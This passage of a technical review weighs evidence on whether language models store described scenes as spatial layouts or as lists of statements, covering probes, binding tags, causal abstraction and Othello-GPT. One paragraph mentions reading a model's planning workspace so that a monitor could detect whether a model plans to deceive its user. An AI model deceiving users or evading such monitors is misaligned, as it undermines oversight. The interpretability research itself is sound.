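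This can mislead because the model may derive all six statements while it reads the description, and then only have to look up the answer when the question comes. Building a layout also takes computation, so in both cases the computation may happen during reading. The model may also guess from how people usually arrange plates and forks. Using invented object names prevents this.

Confidence should also grow with distance if the model compares imprecise positions. This is the *symbolic distance effect*, in which comparisons are easier the further apart two items lie in an ordering. *Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks* (2026) shows that simple assumptions about noise produce the effect for positions and the reverse for chains of statements. For example, suppose each stored position has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation equal to the gap between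 neighbours. For the chain, suppose each link is right 90% of the time and one wrong link spoils the answer. The expected accuracy is then:

| Places apart | Comparing positions | Chaining statements |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76% | 90% |
| 2 | 92% | 81% |
| 3 | 98% | 73% |

But pairs that are far apart often include an object at one end of the row, and a model can learn the ends separately, because the leftmost object is to the left of everything else. *Relational reasoning and inductive bias in transformers and large language models* (2025) reports that a transformer trained only on adjacent pairs from a series of seven items did better on more distant pairs, and also on pairs that included the first or last item. A full list of statements can also produce the distance effect, if the model compares how many of them place each object on the left. A model with very precise positions would always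 be right, so its accuracy might show no distance effect.

If the model has a layout, moving one object should change all the affected relations together, whereas changing one statement in a list can create a contradiction. Six yes-or-no entries can combine in 64 ways, but only 24 of them describe an order of the four objects. Changing "plate left of fork" to no in the list above, for example, would put the plate left of the glass, the glass left of the cup, the cup left of the fork and the fork left of the plate. Four distinct points on a line cannot be arranged this way.

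The most obvious way to run this test can make a list look like a layout. Researchers often move an object by steering along the direction that a probe has found. In the list above, the direction for the cup's rank runs equally through all three statements about the cup, so steering changes them together. Steering gradually harder may help tell the two formats apart. In a layout, a cup that moves left passes the glass first and the plate later. In the list, the entries for "cup left of glass" and "cup left of plate" both start at 0 and cross the halfway mark together, so the cup passes both objects at once. This works only if the entries are clean 0s and 1s. If the model assigns more confidence to some statements than others, they could change one at a time, as they would in a layout.

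Sakata and colleagues ran a related test on stored facts. They changed only the country a model assigned to a place, then asked about larger regions. When they moved Tiberias from Israel to Morocco, the model also preferred Northern Africa to Western Asia, and Africa to Asia, as its location. For similar location edits in Llama 3.1 8B, the country changed as intended 30% of the time, the region 56% and the continent 63%. When the old and new countries were in the same region, the model kept the correct region 85% of the time.

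Consistent answers after such an edit don't alone show that the model has a layout, because a system that stores "Tiberias is in Israel" and works out the continent from the country would also give them. The percentages fit that explanation rather badly, because the continent shouldn't then change more often than the country. The edit may have pushed the model towards Africa as a whole, but continents may also be easier to change for other reasons. Sakata and colleagues don't claim to have shown how the change spreads.

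Later computation must also use the layout. If it does, erasing the layout should damage the answers, but the same can happen when the model stores a list of separate statements. Suppose the cup is at the far left, so the entries for its three statements are all 1. Erasing the direction that encodes its rank turns all three into 0, which puts the cup at the far right. A researcher might wrongly conclude that the model had used the cup's position rather than three separate statements. Finding a later component that subtracts one position from another would be stronger evidence. If that component compares positions, it should respond in the same way to the same difference, whichever two objects are involved.

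### Matching any network to any algorithm

Another approach, called *causal abstraction*, is to write down a complete algorithm and test whether the model carries it out. Researchers train an *alignment map*, which translates the model's hidden states into a form in which particular parts stand for the algorithm's variables, such as the cup's position. They run the model on two descriptions, translate both hidden states, swap the part for the cup's position, translate back and let the later layers produce an answer. If this answer usually matches the one the algorithm gives after the same swap, the model appears to implement the algorithm.

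Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this test becomes empty if the map can be as complicated as the researcher likes. Almost any network then matches almost any algorithm. Their theorem assumes that:

- the possible inputs are countable, as texts are;
- hidden states at every layer still distinguish every input;
- at every layer, some hidden state leads to each possible output;
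- the network has enough room for the algorithm's steps in the right order;
- the network solves the task.

The second assumption is important because, if a hidden state identifies the exact prompt, an unrestricted map can treat each prompt as a special case. It can then send each swapped state to some hidden state that happens to produce the answer the algorithm requires.

Researchers can train such maps in practice. Sutter and colleagues used a task in which a sentence mentions two people, one of them gives something away, and the model has to name the recipient. They used these maps to align an algorithm for the task with several sizes of Pythia, a family of open-weight models, while the weights were still random. The match was perfect, although these models could not do the task. Linear maps did much worse on untrained models and improved roughly in step with the models' performance.

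Sutter and colleagues did expose the problem with one check. A flexible map trained on one set of names failed when they tested it on another. A researcher who studies positions should likewise test a map on new objects and new kinds of description. But these tests don't limit how complicated the map may be, and in other experiments flexible maps did work on held-out data.

The obvious remedy is to allow only linear maps, but this assumes a particular format, in which the model stores each variable along straight directions. If a model arranged the days of the week in a circle, no single direction would put Monday to Sunday in order, and a researcher looking for one might wrongly conclude that the model had no layout. The researcher could find the circle with a curved map, but with a flexible enough map they would find anything. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to balance a map's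 simplicity against its accuracy, and recommend deciding case by case.

Even linear maps can find things that aren't there. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) looked for the "carry the one" step in Llama 3.1 8B's two-digit addition. Swapping out this step in 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81. Maps that only rotate the hidden states could not control the step, but a slightly more flexible linear map could. The researchers then erased the two dimensions that map had found. The model still got 98.8% of the sums right, compared with 99.1% before, so it hardly seemed to need them. This is strong evidence rather than proof, because models can sometimes compensate for missing parts.

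The map had apparently joined two unrelated directions. One separates sums that involve carrying from sums that don't, and pushing along the other adds or subtracts ten. In a deliberately absurd test on another model, the same method made the gender of a sentence's subject control whether the verb was singular or plural, although gender doesn't affect verb number in English.

A similar mistake could occur with objects on a table. One direction might separate descriptions with the cup on the left from those with it on the right, while another might only make the model more likely to say "left". A map that combined the two would seem to control the cup's position. To detect this mistake, the researchers moved hidden states to many points in the two-dimensional space they had found and recorded the model's output at each. If the feature is genuine, the unaltered prompts already lie in the regions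 that produce their usual answers. In the spurious cases, prompts of both kinds lay together in a region where the output did not change, and the direction that changed the output was perpendicular to the difference between them.

### Distance in a tree

When researchers do find positions in hidden states, the positions need not stand for places. Some of the best-known ones represent grammar. In "the cup near the plate fell", "plate" stands right next to "fell", but grammatically it belongs to "near", which belongs to "cup", which is the subject of "fell". Linguists draw these links as a tree, in which "plate" is three links from "fell". John Hewitt and Christopher Manning found in 2019 that a linear probe could read such distances from BERT, an early transformer. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024) gives the formula:

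```
|| M h1 − M h2 ||²  ≈  number of links between word 1 and word 2
```

The matrix *M* is the same for every sentence, and the left side is the squared distance between the two words' hidden states after *M* transforms them. A researcher recovers the tree by connecting the transformed points with links of the smallest possible total length.

Coenen, Reif and colleagues (2019), in *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT*, explain why the distance is squared. They start with the word at the top of the tree and give every link its own direction, at right angles to all the others. Leaving out the two articles, the example becomes:

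```
fell   (0, 0, 0)
cup    (1, 0, 0)
near   (1, 1, 0)
plate  (1, 1, 1)
```

By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared distance between two words is the number of links between them, so it is 3 for "plate" and "fell" and 2 for "plate" and "cup". The construction works for any tree. Distances in BERT match it only roughly. The average squared length of a link ranges from about 1.2 to 2.5, depending on the grammatical relation.

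These coordinates are also a list of yes-or-no statements. The first number shows whether a word belongs to the branch that starts at "cup", the second the branch at "near", and the third the branch at "plate". A tree-shaped geometry is therefore compatible with a list of separate facts. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* also discusses a suggestion that the difference between two words' vectors encodes the grammatical relation between them. If so, each link in BERT's geometry would be rather like a statement.

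In *H-Probes*, Dawes, Sharma and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to reasoning. They gave models small trees with randomly numbered nodes and asked for the shortest path from one node to another, sometimes by way of a third. One model, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model trained to reason, solved 88.5% of the tasks. The researchers probed its hidden states for the nodes in its final answer. They reduced each hidden state to ten principal components, then trained one probe for the distance between nodes and another for depth below the top of the tree. The distance probe's mean squared error was 0.40 for this model, compared with 1.25 for a chat model of the same size that solved 18% of the tasks.

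Their distance probe uses ordinary rather than squared distance, so it cannot fit the larger trees exactly. Some nodes in those trees have three neighbours, each two links from the others. To match these distances, the node would have to lie halfway between every pair of neighbours, which is impossible. The probe still worked on trees deeper than those it was trained on, while the depth probe did much worse on them.

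To test whether the model used this information, Dawes and colleagues erased the six dimensions that their probes had found. Accuracy fell by about as much as when they erased the six largest principal components of the model's hidden states during its reasoning. This is good evidence that something in those dimensions matters. On school mathematics problems, erasing the distance dimensions lowered the same model's accuracy by 5.5 percentage points, compared with 2.7 for random dimensions. On another set of questions about trees, it made more of the correct answers wrong than random erasure did, but it also corrected some wrong ones, so overall accuracy hardly differed.

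It is less certain what the dimensions represent. In half of the main tasks, the answer is a single shortest path, so the tree distance between any two nodes on it equals the number of steps between them in the written answer. A probe could therefore succeed using only each node's position in the answer. Dawes and colleagues compared their probe's estimates with distances in a shuffled tree, but a probe that used only answer order would beat that baseline too. Tasks with an intermediate stop are a better test because the path can double back, which means two nodes can be further apart in the answer than in the tree. The prompts also contained a drawing of the tree made of text characters, so nodes that were close in the tree were often close on the page.

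Iwan Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, discusses this kind of ambiguity in general terms. For hidden states to mirror a domain, relations among the states must match relations in the domain, but the matching relations can be of different kinds. For example, distance between vectors can stand for closeness in time, in grammar or in a family. Such matches are very common, so Williams, like Yetman, also asks whether the system uses them.

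He adds that a match with one structure may be a by-product of a match with another. If a description mentions objects from left to right, a direction that seems to track their positions on the table may only track their order in the text.

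## Do models keep the facts of a text as entity, relation and value?

The text "Alice lives in France and Bob lives in Thailand" contains two facts, each with an entity (Alice or Bob), a relation (lives in) and a value (France or Thailand). If a model stored only the names and the countries, it would store the same thing for a text in which Alice and Bob had swapped countries. It also needs *binding*, a link recording which value belongs to which entity under which relation. Every list of statements contains such links, so researchers must find them to show that a model uses a propositional format. Finding them isn't enough, though, because a model can also record links as positions.

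### Beakers and chests

Li, Nye and Andreas (2021), in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, looked for facts of this kind in BART and T5, two early transformers. Some of their texts list the contents of several beakers and then give instructions to pour, drain or mix them. Others come from a text game in which the player opens chests and picks up keys. The texts leave many consequences unstated. For example, after "You pick up the key", the chest is empty, although the sentence doesn't mention the chest.

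Li and colleagues trained both models further on such texts, then trained linear probes to identify which statements about the final scene were true. For T5, the probe got every statement about a given object or pair of objects right in 96.9% of cases in the game and 75.5% with the beakers. Always choosing the most common final state would have scored 81.8% in the game, and assuming nothing had changed would have scored 62.7% with the beakers. The probe got the whole scene right in only 53.8% of cases in the game and 14.3% with the beakers.

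They also tested whether the models used this information. They wrote pairs of texts about the same beakers, one ending with an instruction to empty the first beaker and the other with an instruction to empty the second. Then, in the first text, they replaced the hidden states for the second beaker's description with those from the second text. If the hidden states carry the facts, both beakers should now count as empty, although only one of them is empty in each text. T5's next instruction made sense for two empty beakers 75.4% of the time, compared with 37.9% for the first text and 29.1% for the second when the hidden states were unaltered.

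This experiment depends on the encoder in BART and T5, which lets every token take information from later tokens as well as earlier ones. The opening description of a beaker can therefore come to reflect what happens to it afterwards. In current models such as Llama and Qwen, a token can take information only from earlier tokens.

The results don't identify a format either. The probes produced statements because Li and colleagues trained them on statements, and a linear probe can also read statements from a representation that stores positions. *Efficient and Interpretable Neural Models for Entity Tracking* (2022) raised a further doubt, because the models' own predictions suggested that they either didn't capture the state of the world or didn't use it.

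### Tags that pair names with countries

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, proposed a specific mechanism for binding. They worked mainly with a 30-billion-weight version of LLaMA, an open-weight model from Meta. Their texts place two people in the capitals of two countries, and the questions ask which city each person lives in. As the model reads, they argue, it gives each name and its country a matching pair of tags, which they call a *binding ID*. A hidden state is then the sum of two vectors:

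```
Alice      =  vector for Alice      +  name tag 1
France     =  vector for France     +  country tag 1
Bob        =  vector for Bob        +  name tag 2
Thailand   =  vector for Thailand   +  country tag 2
```

To answer a question about Bob, the model selects the country whose tag matches his. If this is right, swapping the two country tags should make the model answer that Alice lives in Bangkok.

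Feng and Steinhardt couldn't observe the tags directly, so they estimated the difference between two of them. They subtracted the first country's hidden state from the second's and averaged the result over many texts. The countries varied from text to text, so their own vectors cancelled out, leaving country tag 2 minus country tag 1. Adding this difference to the first country's hidden state and subtracting it from the second's swaps the tags without changing the countries. The same method works for names.

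| Tags swapped | Accuracy for the first person | Accuracy for the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Countries | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Names | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Both | 0.97 | 0.99 |

Scores near zero mean that the model consistently gave the other person's city after the swap. If the swap had only made it guess between the two cities, it would have been right about half the time. Swapping both sets of tags, which restores the original pairs, also restored almost all of the accuracy. When Feng and Steinhardt used random vectors instead of the tag differences, accuracy stayed at 97% or more.

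The tags also seem to be separate from a word's place in the text. When Feng and Steinhardt changed the transformer's information about token positions so that the two names appeared to have traded places, the answers hardly changed. Tags estimated from one task worked in others, and every sufficiently large model they examined in the LLaMA and Pythia families used them. But they found one question-answering task for which the model used a different mechanism.

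A binding ID records that two things belong together, but not how they are related. This is enough when every sentence is about where someone lives, but a list of statements also has to distinguish "lives in" from "was born in".

### Reading out whole statements

Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, used the tags to turn hidden states into complete statements. Their texts give the country, job and favourite food of two people. The model was Tulu 2 13B, a version of Llama 2 that its developers trained to follow instructions. A *propositional probe* works in three steps:

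1. Four linear probes, for names, countries, jobs and foods, check every token's hidden state at layer 20. Each returns an item, such as "Italy", or nothing.
2. For each country, job or food, the method compares its tag with the tag of every name, using the hidden states at layer 15.
3. The method combines the value with the name whose tag is most similar, and outputs a statement such as LivesIn(Carol, Italy).

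The second step requires knowing which part of a hidden state contains the tags. To find it, Feng and colleagues moved both people's tags to the midpoint between them, which left the model's answers about who lived where at chance. Then they looked for pairs of small changes, one to a name and one to a country, that made the right answer more likely only when combined. They used these changes to identify 50 dimensions out of 5,120. Swapping two names' values in those dimensions swapped their countries. The swap also worked for texts about three people, although the search had used only two.

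Feng and colleagues trained the probes on sentences from a simple template, then tested them also on short stories and Spanish translations. The table shows how closely the probes' statements and the model's answers when asked each matched the correct statements. Each score is the number of correct statements found, divided by the number of different statements in the found and correct lists combined.

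| Text | Model's answers | Probes | Answers after "Always answer the opposite." | Probes after the same instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.99 |
| Short story | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.48 | 0.90 |
| Spanish translation | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.51 | 0.76 |

The probes found all six statements without adding a wrong one in 97% of the template texts, 55% of the stories and 26% of the translations.

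The instruction to answer the opposite changed the model's answers but hardly affected the probes. This isn't very surprising, because a model has to represent the right answer to avoid it. In a second, more informative test, Feng and colleagues trained the model to give wrong answers about Spanish texts. Its answers then scored 0.00, but the probes still scored 0.68.

Feng and colleagues also tested gender bias. One text puts a nurse in Singapore and a CEO in Canada, then adds that the person in Singapore is male and the person in Canada is female. When asked for the CEO's gender, the model often followed the stereotype instead of the text. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026), in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, estimate from the published graph that the model's answers were right 100% of the time when the text matched the stereotype and 56% when it didn't.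 Their estimates for the tags are 93% and 83%, so the tags were less biased than the answers but not free of bias. Feng and colleagues conclude that bias affects both how the model links the facts and how it answers questions about them.

These experiments are good evidence that a model can hold the right links while giving the wrong answer. They are weaker evidence for a propositional format, because the method, not the model, assembles the statements. The method infers the relation from the type of value, so if the value is a country, it infers LivesIn. That wouldn't work for left-of(cup, plate), where both items are objects and either could come first.

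### A grid of entities and relations

Dai and colleagues studied texts in which the type of value doesn't give the relation away. Each text has three entities and four relations, and all 12 values are of the same type. One of their examples can be written as a table:

```
          born in     lives in    loves      dislikes
Brad      Paris       Houston     London     Detroit
Gary      Austin      Berlin      Chicago    Portland
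James     Hamilton    Split       Atlanta    Dallas
```

GPT-4o-mini rewrote the facts as short stories, 1,000 for each of five subjects, such as cities, jobs and family members, and the models received only the stories, not this table. Dai and colleagues numbered the entities and the relations in the order the story introduces them, then labelled each value with the numbers of its entity and its relation. Berlin is (2, 2) because Gary is the second person and "lives in" is the second relation.

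They then trained probes to read both numbers from the hidden state of the value's token in Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 8B. The method resembles principal component analysis, but finds directions that help predict the numbers. The signal was strongest in the middle layers, around layer 15, and two to five directions were enough to read both numbers almost perfectly. Plotted along the two most useful directions, the hidden states formed a rough grid, with one axis for the entity and the other for the relation.

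Dai and colleagues call each place in the grid a cell. To find out whether the model uses the cells, they picked 10,000 points on the plane and moved the hidden states of values from 50 texts towards them. At each point they recorded a score for how strongly the model favoured the value as an answer. The plane divided into regions, each belonging to one combination of entity and relation, and a value's score fell smoothly as its hidden state moved away from the centre of its region. Some plots were missing cells, probably because two dimensions weren't enough to separate them all.

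In a further experiment, they changed which value the model looked for instead of moving the values. They asked questions by example, such as "given like Sean to Perm, Jose to?", where Perm is the city Sean lives in. To answer, the model has to take the relation from the example and the entity from the question, then find the value for that combination. Another text says where a table and a brush were made and designed. If the example pairs the table with Australia, where it was made, the answer for the brush is China, where the brush was made. Shifting the hidden state for "Australia" one step along the relation axis moved the model towards France, where the brush was designed. Shifting the entity moved it towards the next entity's value. In all five subjects, the score of the original answer fell and the score of the neighbouring cell's value rose. Disturbing the values' hidden states along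 the grid's directions greatly reduced accuracy, while disturbing them along random directions had little or no effect.

This code is geometric, but it encodes propositions. Berlin's position in the grid records that Gary lives there, not where Berlin is. Austin and Berlin are neighbours because the story mentions both in connection with Gary. If the story had introduced James before Gary, the two men's rows would have swapped places, although all 12 facts would have stayed the same. The positions also don't imply new facts about the cities, whereas pins on a map would show how far apart they are.

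The axes reflect more than word order. When the texts gave the relations in a different order for later entities than for the first, probes trained on the original texts still worked, with an R squared of around 0.8. Relations with similar meanings, such as hating a job and disliking it, also produced similar positions.

Whether the cells lie in order is less certain. Dai and colleagues trained probes to predict 1, 5, 30 and 100 instead of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and these worked almost as well. They conclude that the model encodes order but not exact numbers. However, the probes could also work if the three entity tags and four relation tags pointed in unrelated directions, because the differences among the tags would span five dimensions, enough for a linear probe to assign any number to each tag. The experiment with 10,000 points doesn't rule out unordered tags either, because a value's score should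 still be highest near its original position, where the intervention changes least.

The grid also varies with the subject. Probes trained on one subject often did poorly on another. Adding a correction vector helped, but Dai and colleagues calculated a separate vector for each cell and acknowledge that the vector itself may contain some information about which cell was involved. The probes worked better on real documents that more closely resembled their training examples.

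On the gender bias test with the same model, Tulu 2 13B, their method found the right person 95% of the time when the text matched the stereotype and 94% when it didn't. They had trained their probe on texts with the same template as the test but different words, which probably made the task easier than it was for Feng and colleagues' method.

### More than one way to find a value

Longer lists give better evidence that models encode order. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, studied how models find a value among as many as 20 groups of linked items. They distinguish three mechanisms:

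- A *positional* mechanism looks for the group at a certain place in the list.
- A *lexical* mechanism looks for the group that contains the item in the question.
- A *reflexive* mechanism follows a pointer to the answer itself.

The mechanisms normally give the same answer, so Gur-Arieh and colleagues designed pairs of texts for which they give different answers. In one text, Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Tim loves. In the other, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Ann loves. The researchers copied the final token's hidden state from the second text into the first, at the last layer before the model retrieves an answer. The model should then answer jam if the copied state encodes "second group", ale if it encodes Ann, and pie if it contains a pointer to pie.

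All three mechanisms showed up in the answers. In Gemma 2 2B, position almost entirely determined the answer at the beginning and end of a 20-group list, but accounted for only about 20% of answers in the middle. Many of the remaining answers fitted none of the three mechanisms, and these tended to come from groups close to the position that the copied state encoded. Unordered tags wouldn't produce this pattern. The mistakes look like those of a system that stores positions along a line and confuses neighbouring ones.

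Models need the reflexive mechanism because the hidden state for "Tim" in "Tim loves tea" can't include tea, which comes later. When asked who loves tea, a model therefore can't find Tim by searching for a name marked with tea. To confirm that the model uses a pointer, the researchers copied a hidden state whose answer, cod, didn't appear in the first text. The model didn't answer cod, presumably because the pointer had nothing to point to. The model did answer cod when they copied the state from one layer later, after it had retrieved the answer.

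Gur-Arieh and colleagues combined the mechanisms in a simple formula. The score for group *i* is:

```
score(i) =  bell curve centred on the encoded position
          + a bonus if i contains the item in the question
          + a bonus if i is where the pointer leads
```

The width of the bell curve depends on the position. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match with the model's probabilities, this formula averaged 0.95. A version that used only an exact position averaged 0.44, which is worse than treating all groups as equally likely (0.50). The same mixture of mechanisms appeared in nine models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 2 to 72 billion weights.

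This mixture of mechanisms makes it hard to assign binding a single format. The positional mechanism confuses neighbouring items, as a layout with imprecise positions would, while the other two pick out one particular item, as a search through a list would. Models seem to rely on those two mechanisms when the positions become too imprecise.

### When the facts change

In the experiments on binding, each fact stays true to the end of the text. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) instead uses texts that list the contents of seven boxes and then describe objects being added, removed or moved to another box. The model has to complete an unfinished sentence at the end of each text, such as "Box 1 contains the".

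Tang and colleagues tested whether CodeLlama 13B keeps a record of all seven boxes and updates it after each step, as a person might. They trained one set of probes to predict which box each object was in and another to predict whether the object was in the box that the last sentence asks about. Both sets used the hidden state of the final "the". On objects that the text had mentioned, the first set never reached 30% accuracy (chance is about 12%). The second reached nearly 90% (chance is 50%). The researchers also looked for a box's updated contents at the tokens of each instruction and didn't find them there.

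Once the question specifies a box, the model seems to collect the relevant facts from the whole text in parallel rather than work through the changes one by one. If it processed the changes in order, the box's earlier contents should be readable in earlier layers and its later contents in later layers, but Tang and colleagues found no such sequence.

Li and colleagues did recover the state of a scene, but under different conditions. BART and T5 could use later text to revise their hidden states for earlier objects, and Li and colleagues had trained them further on the same kind of text. Their probes also read each object's own tokens, whereas a single final token may not hold information about every box. Tang and colleagues' results are evidence against an up-to-date layout of the scene, but not against separate links attached to individual words. In fact, positional information was encoded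 along much the same directions when a new object was put in a box as in the opening description.

Removing an object works differently. When the jar is taken out of box 2, the models mark it with a tag that makes "jar" a less likely answer for any box. If a second jar were in box 5, the tag could make the models miss it too, whereas deleting in(jar, box 2) from a list of statements would not affect the second jar. Tang and colleagues predicted several kinds of mistake from this mechanism and then found them in the models' answers. Cancelling the tag corrected some of these mistakes.

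### Who treated whom

Binding is harder when either of two entities could fill either role, which never happens with names and countries. For example, "the doctor treated the nurse" and "the nurse treated the doctor" contain the same words. *A Bag of Concepts?* (Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues, 2026) tested such sentences in the open-weight models Qwen3.6 27B, Gemma 3 12B and an instruction-trained Gemma 3 27B.

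They were particularly interested in a small part of the hidden state that other researchers had recently proposed as a workspace. It consists of directions linked to words the model might use later and accounts for 6 to 7% of the variation in hidden states. If developers could read a model's plans there, they could check them before the model acts. But a monitor would need to tell whether the model plans to deceive the user or the user plans to deceive the model.

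The evaluation used 2,400 sentences per model, with four grammatical constructions and each person mentioned first and second equally often. Linear probes tried to read from the end of the sentence who had acted on whom:

| Read from | Qwen3.6 27B | Gemma 3 12B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full hidden state | 0.989 | 0.975 | 0.978 |
| Hidden state without the workspace | 0.984 | 0.949 | 0.974 |
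| Workspace | 0.587 | 0.573 | 0.574 |
| Random directions, same number | 0.643 | 0.589 | 0.590 |

Chance is 0.5, so the workspace contained very little readable information about roles, less than the same number of random directions contained. Almost all of the role information was elsewhere in the hidden state.

The interventions gave less clear results. In two of the models, pushing along a role direction in the workspace changed who the model said had acted. But the change didn't depend on the person's actual role any more than it did with control directions. Dawlah and colleagues take this to mean that the workspace affects what a model reports about roles, not how it assigns them. However, their edits failed a separate strength check in all three models, so they may have been too weak to produce an effect that depends on role. Removing the workspace's ten most active directions at the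 person's token lowered Gemma 3 27B's accuracy on roles from 99% to 74%, while removing random directions did no comparable damage. The other two models showed no clear damage specific to roles.

The high scores for the full hidden state came from probes tested on the same pairs of people they had trained on, such as doctors and nurses. When Dawlah and colleagues trained the probes on two pairs and tested them on a third, the score at the end of the sentence fell to 0.283. A result so far below chance suggests a problem with the test. At the person's own token, the scores were 0.594 to 0.644. If a model stored "the one who acts" as a separate part of a statement, a probe that found it for doctors and nurses should also work for drivers and passengers. The probes may instead have learned what a hidden state looks like when a doctor treats a nurse.

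### Parts, roles, recombination and inference

A propositional format needs reusable parts, and the swapping experiments provide good evidence that names, relations and values behave to some extent like such parts. When Feng and Steinhardt swapped the tags, LLaMA placed Alice in Bangkok, although the text had put her in Paris. Dai and colleagues could change the entity and the relation separately.

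The evidence about roles is much weaker. In most of these texts, people or products are always the entities, and countries, jobs or foods are always the values, so the model never has to work out whether Alice lives in France or France lives in Alice. In left-of(cup, plate) and left-of(plate, fork), however, the plate is the value in one statement and the entity in the other, so the plate would need two tags or two cells. Dai and colleagues didn't study how a model assigns positions when an entity later becomes a value, and they list this as an open question.

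Few of the tasks require much inference. LLaMA had to combine the fact that Alice lived in France's capital with its knowledge that the capital is Paris. The question about the CEO's gender required two statements from the text, but the model may have linked them while reading. The box task comes closest to a problem with several steps, but the models gathered the facts for it in parallel. None of these experiments shows a model applying a rule to one stored statement after another.

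## Do models give the objects in a described scene positions in space?

A model can represent who lives in which country without a spatial layout, but a layout would be more useful for a text that describes objects on a table. Researchers began looking for such a layout in 2022, in a small transformer that had learnt a board game, and later studies of language models used many of their methods.

### The board in Othello-GPT

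In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each new disc has to trap a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another disc of its own colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. For *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer called Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves. Its input was only the names of the squares played, such as D3 or E3, and it learnt to predict the next one. Although it never received the rules or a picture of the board, only 0.01% of its top predictions were illegal moves. Memorised games can't explain this result, because a second copy had an error rate of 0.02% even though its training data left out every game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves.

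Li and colleagues then trained probes to predict from the model's hidden states whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes got more than 20% of squares wrong at every layer, but small neural networks, which are more flexible, got as few as 1.7% wrong. The neural networks still got about 25% wrong on a copy of the model with random weights. To test whether the model used the information, they adjusted its hidden states until the probe's output for one square changed to a different disc. The model's predictions then had an average of 0.12 errors when compared with the moves that would be legal on the altered board, against 2.68 without the adjustment.

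The linear probes had failed because of their labels. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that linear probes work almost perfectly if the labels are "mine", "yours" and "empty", relative to the player about to move. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares both sets of labels with a floor, the accuracy a linear probe can reach from a record of where each player placed discs, ignoring changes of colour. With black and white as labels, a probe of the hidden states reached 74.5%, slightly below the floor of 76.2%. With "mine" and "yours" it reached 98.6%, against a floor of 80.3%, so the model must have computed which discs had changed colour. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) reports that erasing the directions a probe had used reduced probe accuracy from 99.4% to chance, even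 when a new probe was trained, so the model apparently has no second linear copy of the board at the layer tested.

These probes don't show that the model has a spatial layout of the board. They read 64 separate facts, such as mine(C4), and would work equally well if the model stored those facts as a list in any order. With such a list, the model would also need rules about which squares are next to each other to predict legal moves. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) similarly points out that Othello-GPT could have used randomly scattered directions for the squares and tracked their spatial relations with a separate mechanism.

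Better evidence comes from how the directions for different squares relate to each other. When Li and colleagues plotted their probes' directions using principal component analysis and connected neighbouring squares, they got a distorted grid. But a network with random weights also produced a grid, only more jumbled. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, studied the arrangement with a probe that builds each direction from parts:

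```
score(square, content) = r(square) · B f(content)
```

Here *r* is a list of 52 numbers for each square, *f* is a pair of numbers for each possible content, and *B* is a table that the probe computes from the hidden state. A square has the same *r* whatever is on it, so *r* captures what the three directions for that square have in common. The probe was right 99% of the time and used just over half as many parameters as separate linear probes.

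Lee and colleagues found that about 60% of the squares with the most similar *r* to a given square were its true neighbours on the board. The number of rows and columns between two squares explained 54% of the variation in how similar their lists were. This figure fell to 24% when the researchers replaced the model's hidden states with artificial ones, in which every combination of square and content had its own random direction. The method and the typical arrangement of discs in real games therefore produce some, but not all, of the pattern.

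Othello-GPT seems to store statements about squares, and its representations of the squares are arranged somewhat like the board. Training fixes this arrangement, and only the contents of the squares change from game to game. When Lee and colleagues edited the contents, the predicted moves changed almost exactly as they should. But they never changed the squares' positions, and they don't claim that the model uses the arrangement, which could be a by-product of correlations between the discs on neighbouring squares. A cup in a described scene is a harder case, because a text can put it anywhere, so the model would have to compute its position while reading.

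### Relation words and diagonals

In *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025) tested whether Llama 3.2 3B, a small open-weight model, represents the positions of objects in space. They combined 61 household objects and six relations into sentences such as "The cup is above the table." They reasoned that if the model had a three-dimensional layout, opposite relations such as "above" and "below" should correspond to opposite directions in its hidden states, and the direction for a diagonal relation should be the sum of the directions for the two relations that make it up.

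Linear probes at the end of the sentence identified the relation every time at all three layers reported. But the sentence contains the relation word, so a model that retained only the word "above" would give the same result. The probes therefore show that the model encodes which relation the sentence named, but not whether it encodes the cup's position.

To study the directions, Tehenan and colleagues averaged the hidden states for each relation. They added the averages for "above" and "right", for example, and compared the sum with the average for the diagonal. Their measure was the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. They did this for the full hidden states and again after a projection that keeps only the two or three directions along which the basic relations differ most. They also scored how well opposite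 relations lined up, with higher values for a better match. The results at layer 24 were:

| | Full hidden states | After projection |
|---|---|---|
| Diagonals in a plane and the sums of their parts (average) | 0.40 | 0.99 |
| Diagonals in three dimensions and the sums of their parts (range) | 0.25 to 0.41 | 0.82 to 1.00 |
| Above and below | 0.45 | 0.98 |
| Left and right | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| In front and behind | 0.11 | 1.00 |

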